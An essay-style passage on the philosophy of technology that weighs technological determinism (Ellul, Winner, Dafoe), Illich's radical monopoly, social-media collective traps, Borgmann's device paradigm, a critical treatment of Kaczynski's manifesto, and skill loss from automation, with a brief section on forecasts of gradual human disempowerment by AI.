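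Winner also claimed that a design can settle a political dispute without anybody debating it. His most famous example, Robert Moses's low overpasses on Long Island, is a poor one. The sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that New York barred buses from its parkways anyway, that low bridges were normal on such roads, and that other roads led to the beaches. The suspicion that Moses built the overpasses low to keep buses out has some basis, because the historian Thomas Campanella later found that those on one of his parkways were on average more than a foot lower than those on comparable roads nearby. But even if the story is true, it describes a man misusing an overpass, so it can't show how technology does harm when nobody misuses it.

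The tomato harvester, which Winner discusses in the same essay, is a much better example. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picks tomatoes in a single pass, and bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes to survive it. Each harvester cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. Winner found no plot against small farmers or pickers, but he reports that the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. By his account, about 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s, although the state was producing more tomatoes than before.

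Politics did help the harvester spread, however. At the end of 1964 the United States ended a programme that brought in Mexican farm workers, and growers who had lost their cheap pickers bought machines. A different decision about migration might have delayed the harvester for years.

### The bicycle and the boiler

Sociologists and historians of technology tend to find decisions like that one everywhere. *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, 2021) describes a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats technology and society as shaping each other.

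Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who founded the social construction of technology approach, described the classic case in 1984. Victorians disagreed about what a bicycle was for. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and a little dangerous, while women in long skirts and older riders thought it was unsafe. The low "safety" bicycle with air-filled tyres eventually became the standard, but engineers in the 1870s could not have deduced this from mechanics, because it depended on which riders the makers listened to.

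Pinch and Bijker show convincingly that people can influence the form a technology takes, but they are less convincing as an answer to Ellul. Sporting cyclists laughed at the air tyre until riders using it began to win races, and then accepted it because it had publicly proved more efficient. Explaining how one bicycle beat another also leaves open whether Victorian England could have declined bicycles altogether. Winner complained in 1993 that sociologists of this school explain how technologies arise but pay little attention to how they then affect people, including those who had no say in the design.

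Andrew Feenberg, an American philosopher, attacked Ellul and Heidegger more directly in *Questioning Technology* (1999) and other works. He accused them of essentialism, which means treating technology as if every device shared one fixed nature, such as efficiency or control. Feenberg thinks "efficient" means little until someone specifies a technology's purpose and which harms and expenses count against it. His best example is the steamboat boiler. Explosions killed or injured more than 5,000 people in the United States between 1816, when reformers first proposed regulation, and 1852, when it took effect. Safer boilers cost more, but once the law required them, engineers took safety for granted and looked for the most efficient boiler that wouldn't explode.

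Heidegger is very vulnerable to this charge. In a 1949 lecture he said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. An account of technology that finds no essential difference between the two can't help anyone decide which technologies to accept. Heidegger's membership of the Nazi Party from 1933 to 1945 makes the remark worse, but the philosophical fault would be there whoever had said it.

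Ellul's account is more convincing because it explains in detail how people's interests drove the spread of technique, without giving technology a mysterious essence. He says the French revolutionary state adopted technique to gain power, and the bourgeoisie followed when they saw how much money they could make. Workers resisted, and some were still demanding the suppression of machinery in 1848. They accepted technique after Marx told them to blame the masters rather than the machines, and after they began to benefit from shorter hours and better transport.

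Readers disagree about how fatalistic Ellul was about the future. EBSCO summarises him as believing that people are powerless and can only go ahead. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* defends him against the label of doomsayer, which it calls "unjust and superficial". Both readings have support. In his foreword to the American edition, Ellul listed three things that might change the outcome: a general war, enough people waking up to the danger, or an intervention by God. But in the last chapter he says of the technical world, "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided."

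Believing that a technology is unavoidable may help to make it so, because citizens who believe this have no reason to argue about it. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism. This is a good reason to be careful with determinism, but it does not show that determinism is false.

### Competition in place of essence

The historian Lynn White wrote in 1962 that a new device opens a door but doesn't compel anyone to enter. Dafoe, who was head of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when 80,000 Hours interviewed him, has an answer to this: "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He had set out the argument in an article in 2015, and it needs no fixed essence of technology. It has four steps:

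1. A new technology appears, and each society is free to adopt it or leave it alone.
2. One society adopts it and becomes richer or better armed.
3. The others lose trade, land or security to the adopter, unless they adopt the technology too.
4. Given enough time, most of the societies that remain use it, including some whose members would have preferred life without it.

The advantage can be small. If one economy grows by 2 per cent a year and another of the same size by 1 per cent, the first will be about 2.7 times as large after a century.

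Wars are rare, so the pressure they put on governments to modernise is hard to see up close, and much of it works through fear of losing. Dafoe compares this to aircraft design. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes to find the best one, and governments likewise imagine losing a war and modernise before anybody attacks. He thinks this helps explain why scholars disagree about how much control people have over technology. Those who study a few inventors in detail see people making choices, while those who study centuries see a trend that nobody seems to control. Both can be right, because individual choices can shape the details while competition shapes the long-term trend.

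One of his examples, drawn from the historian Thomas Hughes, is British electricity. He says Britain kept small local power systems because they suited its idea of local democracy, and gave them up for a national grid when the Second World War made the extra cost intolerable. The dates don't quite fit, since Parliament had already set up a board in 1926 to build the grid. Ordinary economic pressure must have driven much of the change before the war. His clearest example is Japan, which restricted firearms for roughly 200 years until American steamships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open.

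Farming may be the best evidence that this process can do harm. Dafoe thinks the typical person's health and welfare probably fell between the agricultural revolution and the industrial one. But early farmers could feed many more people from the same land than foragers could, so they could outnumber their neighbours without living better than them.

### How much of Ellul survives

Dafoe's argument supports part of Ellul's conclusion. Automatic choice is plausible when a technology, such as the steam engine or the missile, would make a society much richer or stronger, and the society has rivals who can exploit its refusal to adopt it. Such technologies will also tend to spread everywhere, as Ellul thought. Ellul anticipated Dafoe's argument when he wrote that the French state developed technique because it was useful against enemies at home and abroad.

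But Dafoe's argument covers much less of life than Ellul meant to cover. No country has lost a war because its nurses took time to sit with dying patients. Many small refusals of efficiency could together make a country poorer, but rich countries seem to have plenty of room for them. Germans work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans, and Germany has not been conquered as a result. Where rivals can't punish a refusal, Dafoe's argument gives no reason to think that the efficient method must win. If it wins anyway, as it often does in hospitals, the cause must be budgets, habits, the law or the pressure individuals put on one another, and people can change at least some of these.

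Self-augmentation doesn't depend on competition between societies, because engineers will combine methods whether or not a rival threatens them. But a government can change the direction of technology by funding some combinations and forbidding others.

Ellul's claim that technique escapes moral control needs the most revision. On Dafoe's account, a society can follow its values for as long as it can withstand the disadvantages of doing so. In Japan that was about eight generations, which would be long enough for most people deciding how to live. Competition also doesn't always favour what is bad for people. It favoured early farming despite the harm to farmers, but it has also favoured mass literacy and public health, because armies and factories need people who are healthy and can read. Competition doesn't select for flourishing, which is a serious problem, but it will sometimes promote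 it by accident.

Competition can also weaken. Dafoe says military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks claims about national security still influence governments. If rivals could agree not to use a technology, they would feel less pressure to adopt it. Ellul called guiding technology a vain hope, but if competition can weaken, guiding it is an extremely difficult diplomatic problem rather than an impossible one.

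If Dafoe is right, much of the danger comes from rivalry, and a world with the same technology but less rivalry would be considerably safer. This is a problem for the view that technology itself is the main danger. Defenders of that view can reply that powerful technology raises the stakes of every rivalry, since a technologically backward country could safely stay that way if no rival had steamships. That seems right, but it makes technology one of two causes, alongside rivalry.

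### Forecasts without opponents

The same dispute has reached forecasts about AI. Some researchers expect "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control of their institutions little by little, without a sudden takeover. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two such scenarios, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, as "essentially technologically deterministic". He objects that all the feedback between AI and society in these scenarios makes matters worse, because people never notice what is happening and then push back hard enough to change it.

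Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, lists social processes that might change the course. People act on how they interpret a technology as well as on what it does, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. They also organise, as American screenwriters did when they went on strike for rules on AI. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will resent any system that seems to limit their freedom. Laws and welfare systems differ, so the European Union might absorb job losses better than the United States. He also suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a "social singularity", an upheaval large enough to stop such AI from arriving.

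He grants that technical limits constrain what can happen, and that a gradual scenario could unfold as described for a long time before any revolt. He also warns that societies' past success in correcting themselves doesn't guarantee they will manage it with AI.

His complaint about the scenarios is justified, because a forecast in which billions of people lose their influence and hardly anyone objects leaves out something important. His historical examples are less encouraging. He admits that machine-breaking by the Luddites and later rioters often had only a short-lived direct effect. He also describes how Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846, and how the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped settle the same question in the United States. People and politics chose the gauge, but railways still spread in both countries.

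Resistance in one country also does little to reduce pressure from another. Jedlička says that a scenario built around an arms race between the United States and China, the kind of pressure Dafoe describes, may be closer to reality than a smooth worldwide rollout. Even if an American movement were strong enough to halt AI development, China would have to stop too, or Americans would have to accept the risk of falling behind.

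## Why can people not simply decline a technology?

Dafoe's argument explains why a country may have to adopt a technology its people dislike or risk invasion, but a person can go without a smartphone and face no such risk. An optimist can therefore tell critics to avoid the technologies they dislike and let other people enjoy them. This answer works for many products. Someone who dislikes electric toothbrushes can keep using an ordinary one, and his neighbours' toothbrushes won't affect him. It fails when other people's use of a technology changes life for those who abstain.

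### Two thresholds

Ivan Illich thought that many tools pass two thresholds as they spread. A tool brings large gains after the first, but after the second it starts to defeat the purpose people adopted it for. His main example in *Tools for Conviviality* is medicine. He put its first threshold around 1913, when a patient began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor. He put the second in the mid-1950s, when he thought medicine had begun to create new kinds of illness. The second date is hard to accept, because Americans now live about nine years longer than they did then, and medicine deserves some of the credit.

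Illich (1973), in *Energy and Equity*, applied the idea to transport and put the second threshold at about 15 miles an hour. Motor vehicles slower than that help people do things they couldn't do on foot or by bicycle. He argued that faster vehicles take up more room, cost more and move people's destinations further apart, until society as a whole spends more time on travel than the vehicles save. He admitted that there was little research on how vehicles affect people's use of time, so the figure of 15 is best treated as a guess.

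### How walking stops working

Illich's term "radical monopoly" describes a tool so dominant that people can no longer meet a need without it. Cars have a radical monopoly when people need one to buy food, even if they can choose among fifty makes. An ordinary monopoly would only limit which make they could buy, as would happen if Ford drove every other carmaker out of business.

Illich observes that ambulances let health authorities put clinics further away than a parent can carry a sick child, and that doctors stop visiting homes because patients can now travel to hospital. When heavy trucks reach a village in the Andes, he writes, part of its local market disappears. A villager who then refuses to use motor vehicles doesn't get the market back, and she has to walk the same distances that everyone else rides.

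His other example is shoes. Many people in South America went barefoot or wore sandals without trouble until, in some countries, schools, employers and public offices began turning away barefoot people. This required no conspiracy with the shoe industry. A car park that accepts payment only through an app excludes people in much the same way. Officials could repeal rules like these in a week, whereas a suburb built for cars might take decades to rebuild.

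People can depend completely on something and still be glad of it. Most city dwellers couldn't manage without piped water, and few would rather carry water from a well. To show that a radical monopoly is harmful, Illich also had to show that the tool serves people badly. He tried to do this for the car by arithmetic.

### Less than five miles an hour

Illich claimed that the typical American man devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car. That includes time spent driving, sitting in traffic and looking for parking, as well as earning the money for the car, petrol, insurance, tolls, taxes and fines. In return he travels 7,500 miles, or about 4.7 miles for each hour, which is only a little faster than walking. Illich left out the hours spent in garages, traffic courts and hospitals, and including them would lower the speed further.

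The result depends mostly on the hours of paid work. At an average of 25 miles an hour, driving 7,500 miles takes 300 hours. Even if parking and traffic jams double that, 1,000 of the 1,600 hours remain for paid work. American workers earned roughly $4 an hour in 1973, so this man would be spending about $4,000 a year on his car, roughly the price of a new one. That is hard to believe of a typical driver. The essay gives no source for the 1,600 hours, though Illich later credited two colleagues, Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Jean Robert, with documenting his argument about transport.

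Readers can redo the sum with their own numbers. If a car travels at *v* miles an hour and costs *c* dollars a mile, and its driver earns *w* dollars an hour, each mile takes 1/*v* hours of driving and *c*/*w* hours of work:

effective speed = 1 / (1/*v* + *c*/*w*)

Suppose the car averages 25 miles an hour and costs 15 cents a mile, which is plausible for the period. A man on $4 an hour then has an effective speed of about 13 miles an hour, nearly three times Illich's figure but no better than a bicycle. A man on $2 an hour manages about 9. Even if the car arrived instantly, the better-paid man would average only 27 miles an hour, because he would still have to work to pay for the trip. So Illich was right that extra speed brings diminishing gains, and that the poor get less out of the same car. But the formula implies that cars become better value whenever wages rise faster than the cost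 of driving.

A critic can also question what the miles are worth. Illich wrote that people in countries without a transport industry manage "to do the same" on foot while giving only 3 to 8 per cent of their time to travel. Since he counted sixteen waking hours a day, 8 per cent is about 470 hours a year, in which a fast walker covers fewer than 1,900 miles, not the driver's 7,500. These people reach what they need within a shorter distance, and the car leaves the driver worse off only if his extra miles bring him nothing better. Illich's division treats all miles alike, although driving to a supermarket because the corner shop has closed is a burden, while driving to a better job or to see a daughter in another town is a benefit.

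### Why nobody leaves first

Radical monopoly depends on the alternatives disappearing. People can also get stuck in a collective trap while the alternatives remain. Each person is better off using a technology given that others do, though most would prefer that nobody used it.

A small game with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the pupils in one school year can all join a messaging app. If nobody joins, nothing changes and each pupil scores 0. If everybody joins, they lose sleep and can't concentrate, and each scores −2. A pupil who stays off while all the others are on misses every invitation and scores −6. A pupil who joins when nobody else does enjoys the novelty a little and scores +1.

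| | Everyone else uses it | Nobody else uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **You use it** | −2 | +1 |
| **You abstain** | −6 | 0 |

If everyone else uses the app, a pupil does better by joining, because −2 is better than −6. If nobody else does, she still does better by joining, because +1 is better than 0. Every pupil therefore joins and ends up at −2, when they would all have had 0 if nobody had joined. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A pupil is free to decline, but if she does so alone she drops from −2 to −6, and the others are no better off, since each of them still needs the app to reach everyone else.

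Because a lone user scores +1, each pupil would be tempted to break a promise to quit together, so someone would have to enforce it. If a lone user scored −1 instead, nobody would want to be the only person on the app, and the promise would hold without enforcement.

People can fall into such a trap one at a time. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues explain in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that the first people to join a platform usually like it. Each new member makes staying off a little worse, until even people who never wanted the platform are better off joining. So a platform's popularity is weak evidence that its users are glad it exists.

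### What students would pay

The same economists tested the idea on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, American Economic Review, 2025). They asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. To encourage honest answers, they offered some randomly chosen students a random sum to deactivate, and went ahead only if the student's earlier answers implied that the sum was enough. A student who exaggerated therefore risked missing an offer she would have liked.

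They then asked about quitting when other participating students at the same university had also been asked to quit for pay. Finally, they asked how much each student would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participating students deactivate together.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users need once other students have been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
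| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Users who put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus | 60% | 46% |
| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |
| All respondents who would prefer a world without it | 57% | 58% |

The averages change sign between quitting alone and quitting together, as they would in a collective trap. The most direct evidence against the optimist comes from students who had already declined TikTok, 83 per cent of whom would still pay to have it switched off on their campus. Among users who wished the platforms didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which was the main reason given by 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok.

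The $39 and $37 in the second row suggest that the trap is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the version in which a promise would be enough. Many students would still want to use the apps after their classmates had been asked to leave. But this may be partly because some classmates would have refused and friends at other universities would have stayed on.

The size of the trap is uncertain. On the payment measure, 60 per cent of TikTok users were worse off for having it on campus, but when the researchers asked directly, only 33 per cent preferred a world without it. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure. It seems safe to say that between a third and three-fifths of users would be glad if their platform disappeared.

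The trial also never created a campus without TikTok. Its registry entry (Bursztyn, 2025) describes a lottery that picked only individual students to deactivate. In the manuscript, Bursztyn and colleagues report that they told students the joint shutdown would go ahead if the researchers could recruit two-thirds of the university, and that students gave this about a 45 per cent chance for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's presence even less, so students' doubts about the shutdown may have made the result look milder than it is. Only about half of the people who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually tired of social media. Some of the researchers also have a financial interest in the subject, because they founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media.

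In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) accepts that many users are trapped but doubts that payment questions measure well-being reliably. In his own survey, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site but demand $99 a month to leave it. People hate giving up what they already have, and some who say they would pay nothing are probably protesting against the idea of a fee. The $55 is therefore not a reliable measure of what TikTok is worth to a student. Offers to pay for TikTok's abolition might also be partly a protest. But when the researchers asked students the same questions about navigation apps, the value of everyone having them stayed clearly positive, and only 5 per cent preferred a world without them.

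No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment yet, but an overlapping group of researchers studied a related trap, the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone. *Non-User Externalities and Market Power* (Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the students surveyed, including iPhone users, would prefer to be rid of the green colour. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, the share choosing an Android phone rose by 7.3 percentage points, from 15.8 per cent, when students expected the green bubbles to go. The bubbles won Apple those customers by making other phones more embarrassing, so Apple didn't need to improve its own.

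### Cleaver's objection

The green bubbles fit the view that the trouble lies with companies and their incentives. In *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, Harry Cleaver, a Marxist economist who taught at the University of Texas, makes a broader version of this objection to Illich. He agrees with much of *Tools for Conviviality*, including its account of radical monopoly, but thinks Illich blames tools for what capitalism does. Illich had described industry as a failed experiment in making machines work for people. Cleaver replies that nobody ran that experiment, and that capitalists brought in machines to control workers, because machines don't talk back or go on strike. He accuses Illich of "technology fetishism", which means focusing on the technology and missing the social relations behind it.

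His best evidence is that people can be exploited with very simple tools. After the American Civil War, landowners and merchants used debt to keep freed slaves working long hours as sharecroppers, without any modern machinery. This leaves open whether an industrial tool can do harm when nobody is using it to oppress anyone.

Illich imagined a country with free public transport, paid for by a progressive tax and open to everybody on equal terms, where citizens would still live too far from everything to walk. Cleaver can still blame capitalism for this, because he defines it by the endless work it imposes and not by who owns the machines. By that definition, the Soviet Union was capitalist too. But almost any industrial society would count, which makes his claim very hard to test.

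The Netherlands is a difficult case for both men's arguments. Dutch planners gave cars priority after the war, then changed course in the 1970s, partly because of protests over children killed on the roads. The Dutch now make about a quarter of their trips by bicycle. They loosened the car's monopoly without abolishing capitalism or the car, which is still common there.

Cleaver's objection is stronger in the case of social media. A company that makes its money from advertising gains by making it unpleasant to stay away. For example, TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads. A charity running the same service would have less reason to do this. But students would still miss parties if their friends sent the invitations through the charity's app, so changing the owner would remove only part of the trap.

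### Rules for some technologies

A collective trap is a good reason for a collective rule, because people can want everyone to follow a rule that none of them would gain by following alone. If a school bans phones for everyone, the pupil without one no longer scores −6. Bursztyn and colleagues report that by early 2026, 34 American states had restricted phones in schools and Australia had banned social media accounts for children under 16. Parents can also act together without a law. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, they pledge to delay giving their child a smartphone, and the pledge takes effect once ten families from the child's grade have signed.

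For adults, the economists think closing the platforms would be unrealistic and probably undesirable, since many users benefit. They prefer rules against features that disadvantage non-users, and perhaps a moderate tax. A tax could help some reluctant users leave, but those who stayed would have fewer people to talk to. Whether the apps damage anyone's health is a separate question that requires studies of well-being.

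This is not a case against technology as such. Students didn't feel trapped by maps. In a separate survey with hypothetical questions, many people said they would prefer a world without luxury goods, so a handbag can create the same kind of trap as an app. Some technologies even help people who refuse them. A vaccine, for example, can stop a disease from reaching the unvaccinated. Even Illich wanted to limit speed rather than ban engines. He would have allowed a transport system with speeds of up to 25 miles an hour, with motors for the sick, the old and the "just plain lazy".

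## What do freedom, skill and meaning lose?

Ivan Illich was willing to let lazy people use motors. Albert Borgmann, a philosopher who taught at the University of Montana, thought that sparing people effort could harm them, even when a product works perfectly and everyone who uses it is glad of it. He argued that technology can damage people's activities while improving the goods they receive.

### The hearth and the thermostat

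In a house heated only by a fireplace, somebody has to cut and carry the wood, and somebody has to know how to build a fire and keep it burning. On winter evenings the family sits together in the one warm room. With central heating, anyone can warm every room by turning a dial.

In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), Borgmann called things like central heating "devices". A device supplies a good, which he called a commodity, through machinery that its users don't see and needn't understand. He used the term "device paradigm" for the whole pattern of devices replacing older ways of getting the same goods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* explains that the machinery can change completely while the commodity stays the same, as when a watch with a chip replaces one with a spring. So people come to think that warmth is the same however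 they get it. Borgmann thought they were forgetting the company and the skills that came with heating a home by fire.

Borgmann wanted to protect what he called "focal" things and practices, after *focus*, the Latin word for hearth. A focal thing, such as a hearth, a mountain or a violin, holds people's attention and gives their lives a centre. A focal practice is the regular, skilled activity devoted to it, such as cooking a meal and eating it together. In *The Moral Complexion of Consumption*, Borgmann (2000) writes that such practices lead people to say "There is no place I would rather be", and to feel the same about what they are doing and whom they are with.

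His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A good life needs activities that use people's skill and attention and connect them with other people and with places.
2. People used to do many of these activities because they had to. Nobody ate unless somebody cooked.
3. Devices supply the goods without the activities.
4. When people no longer have to do these activities, most do them less, including many who would have been glad to have done them.
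5. So a society that relies on devices for nearly everything makes its members' lives worse in this respect, even though each device gives them something they want.

Borgmann thought that judging technologies case by case would miss the harm, because it comes from the combined effect of many devices, not from a single microwaved dinner. If he is right, a critic can object to technology in general without finding fault with any particular product.

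People often choose the easier activity over the one they find more absorbing. This counts against the optimist, who will probably attack the fourth premise by arguing that people who really valued cooking would cook. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre (1989) gave pagers to 78 American workers and asked them at random moments for a week what they were doing and how it felt. The workers were absorbed in something that stretched their skills far more often on the job than in their free time, yet they also wished more often on the job that they were doing something else. Borgmann described the same weakness in people who watch others bravely face real challenges on television but never get round to facing any themselves. However, the pager study doesn't show that devices cause this weakness, and the absorbing work was part of an industrial economy.

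Borgmann also thought that the pleasure people get from devices soon fades. Drivers enjoy air conditioning while they remember sweat-soaked clothes, then take it for granted. That may be true of comfort, but clean water prevents cholera whether or not people still take pleasure in it.

He accepted this. He distinguished bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as preparing a meal for friends. He thought that from about 1850 to 1950 technology had mostly removed bad burdens, and that it had turned only later to frivolous aims such as flavoured water in plastic bottles.

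### Who carried the water

The trouble with this distinction is that the same task can be a good burden for one person and a bad one for another. Many people enjoy cooking for friends on a Saturday but would hate to cook for six every day.

Robert Caro's *The Path to Power* (1982) describes farms in the Texas Hill Country before electric pumps arrived in the late 1930s. A family of five used about 200 gallons of water a day, and fetching a year's supply took the equivalent of 63 eight-hour days. Women did much of the carrying, and it left many of them stooped. Borgmann remarked that cities could have kept some of the effort of getting water by installing four public taps on each block. He wasn't recommending this, and he acknowledged that women usually cooked the family dinner. But someone who had carried the water might not miss the effort.

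The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that Borgmann fails to distinguish two kinds of engagement, the effort a task takes and the meaning people find in it. A CD player removes the effort of making music but lets more people listen closely. Borgmann could reply that some of the meaning comes from the effort, since a meal that took all afternoon means something to the guests that a delivered pizza doesn't. That seems right, but the meal may mean even more to them now that the cook could have ordered pizza instead.

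The history of housework partly supports Borgmann. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), Ruth Schwartz Cowan found that stoves and factory goods in American homes mostly replaced chores that men and children had done, such as chopping wood, and left women with about as much housework as before. So the household lost some of its shared work but not the drudgery. In *Dwelling with Smoke and Fire*, Mansfield makes a similar point about time together. The furnace and the electric light let family members spread out through the house, and they shared fewer dinners, though a teenager who wanted to read alone in a warm room would have counted the change as progress.

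Critics also suspect that Borgmann generalised from the lives of educated people. His focal practices include running, skiing, raising horses and reading aloud, which suit a professor in Montana better than a cleaner with two jobs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Michael Power's complaint that only the "heroic or saintly" could live as Borgmann recommends. Borgmann answered that people still have some choice, and that towns can help by paying for playing fields, festivals and places to gather. He conceded that putting the television in the basement might seem "pretty weak tea" compared with the world's larger problems.

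The suspicion is fair, but people without much education value skilled work too. The Yorkshire croppers who attacked shearing frames were defending a trade that had taken them years to learn.

Technology has also created demanding pursuits. Borgmann himself mentions the electric guitar and the sports car, and he treats the difference between devices and focal things as a matter of degree. The Christian writer Andy Crouch makes a similar distinction in *The Life We're Looking For*, which The New Atlantis reviewed. He contrasts an aeroplane, whose passengers cross a continent sitting still, with a bicycle, which extends its rider's strength but won't move without it. Crouch wants more technology to resemble the bicycle, and he approves of an app that organises friends to help people caring for a sick relative.

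If an app can pass the test, the fault lies in one kind of design rather than in technology itself. Borgmann would reply that technology still generally tends towards ease. That tendency is strong, but people also pay for difficulty, as climbing gyms and very hard video games show. Borgmann said that computer games eventually leave people "as sullen as television, chips, and beer", but he offered no evidence.

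### The power process

Theodore Kaczynski, the convicted murderer who wanted industrial society to collapse, had a harsher theory of what people lose. In *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), which he signed "FC", he imagined a man who can have anything by wishing for it. The man enjoys himself at first, then becomes bored, demoralised and perhaps depressed. Kaczynski concluded that people need to have a goal, work for it and reach it, which he called the "power process". He thought most people also need to do this on their own initiative, alone or in a group small enough for each member to matter.

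His argument can be put in four steps:

1. People need to reach goals that take serious effort, and most need to do so under their own direction.
2. Industrial society makes food and shelter easy to get for anyone who obeys an employer, while leaving other needs, such as security, beyond an individual's control.
3. People therefore turn to "surrogate activities", which are artificial goals such as sporting records, most scientific discoveries and ever more money.
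4. Surrogate activities don't satisfy most people, so industrial society leaves most people without something they need.

The first step fits a good deal of psychological research. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, hold that people need autonomy, competence and close ties with others, which they call relatedness. Many studies link all three to well-being. But Deci and Ryan count an action as autonomous if the person endorses it, even if someone else supervises it. A nurse who follows a checklist because she thinks it saves lives is acting autonomously in their sense, though not in Kaczynski's. The power process also doesn't include relatedness as a separate need, and other people matter in it mainly as members of a team.

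The second step describes work inaccurately. Kaczynski claimed that most jobs require little beyond obedience and modest intelligence, but the workers with pagers reported plenty of challenge, and few electricians or midwives would recognise his description. His point about security is stronger, since a worker can do very little about a distant executive who might close her factory. But he also claimed that earlier people could bear their helplessness against disease because they accepted disease as part of nature. If so, helplessness is not always harmful, and the harm depends a lot on whether people think someone is to blame.

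The third step relies on a test for identifying a surrogate activity. A person's goal is a surrogate if he wouldn't feel seriously deprived without it in a life spent mostly on meeting his physical needs, in ways that used his mind and body well. Kaczynski was sure that Emperor Hirohito, who studied marine biology, wouldn't have missed it in such a life. But the test also works in reverse. A marine biologist who loves her work doesn't feel deprived by never hunting for her dinner, and nobody would conclude that hunting is a poor substitute for marine biology. The test shows that people can be content with different lives, without showing which life is real.

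His main evidence for the fourth step is that people absorbed in surrogate activities are never satisfied. A runner always wants to run further, and a scientist who has solved one problem starts on the next. But hunting for food doesn't bring lasting satisfaction either, since the hunter is hungry again the next day.

Kaczynski also denied that society could repair the damage. He argued that people who need autonomy gain nothing from an opportunity that somebody else gives them. An experiment by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin (1976) suggests otherwise. On one floor of an American nursing home, the management encouraged residents to make their own decisions and gave each a plant to look after. On another floor, residents heard that the staff would take care of them, and nurses watered the plants. Residents on the first floor became more active and said they felt happier. The study was small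 and compared only two floors, but those residents seem to have benefited from autonomy that the management gave them.

Kaczynski also wrote that he would oppose industrial society even if most of its members were satisfied, because he found it demeaning to live on surrogate activities. That objection expresses his contempt for a way of life rather than describing a human need. His argument is still a good reason to give people more control over their work, though he thought that kind of reform pointless.

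### What people forget how to do

Illich described how walking stops being useful once shops and clinics have moved away. A tool can also change its user, so that she couldn't give it up even if the shops moved back.

1. People keep most difficult skills only by practising them.
2. A reliable tool removes the usual reason to practise.
3. Its users therefore lose the skill, and their children may never learn it.
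4. People who lack the skill can't tell when the tool is doing the job badly, and they can't manage without it.
5. So a tool that people were free to refuse at first becomes one that they can neither judge nor refuse.

Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs (2005) used Borgmann's ideas to study satellite navigation among Inuit hunters around Igloolik, in Arctic Canada. Experienced hunters find their way by the wind, landmarks and snowdrifts that the prevailing wind has shaped, a skill that takes years of travelling to learn. A GPS receiver can bring a beginner home through fog, but its batteries can fail in the cold, and it points in a straight line, which may run over thin ice. A hunter who has only ever followed the receiver may not see that danger, which a hunter with the old skills will see and go round.

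The fourth premise isn't true of every skill, though. Many people who can't bake know when a loaf is stale, but someone who can't read Japanese can't check a translation from it. The argument is strongest where judging the result takes the same knowledge as producing it, as it does with translations, diagnoses and legal advice.

People have always relied on specialists, and a patient who can't judge one doctor can ask another. The danger is greater when the specialists lose their skills too. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked sixteen airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their manual flying skills had held up fairly well, but many struggled to keep track of where they were, work out what to do next and recognise a failed instrument. Researchers have begun to look for a similar loss among people who work with AI tools.

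An airline can make its pilots practise, so losing the skill isn't inevitable. But practice costs money every year, and the emergency it prepares for may never come, so a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut it. E. M. Forster imagined an extreme case in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops". People live alone in underground rooms where a Machine supplies everything they want, and when it breaks down, nobody remembers how to repair it.

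People can't keep every skill, and many that have disappeared were no great loss. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. The king was probably right about memory, but writing gave people much more than it took. So a critic has to show that a particular lost skill was worth more than whatever replaced it. Borgmann tried to do this for knowledge, warning in 1998 that students were learning to look things up instead of knowing them, and that "empty-headed persons are at the mercy of the whims of society and culture". He had a point, because a reader needs to know something already to notice that an answer is wrong.

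### When machines can do everything

Optimists have long hoped that machines would free people for better things. Robert Skidelsky (2024), in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, recalls that in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a working day of about three hours. Average incomes in rich countries have since risen roughly fivefold, as Keynes expected, but full-time hours have fallen only from about 50 a week to 40. Skidelsky thinks Keynes overlooked, among other things, that people get a sense of identity from their jobs and may feel useless without one, even if they still have an income.

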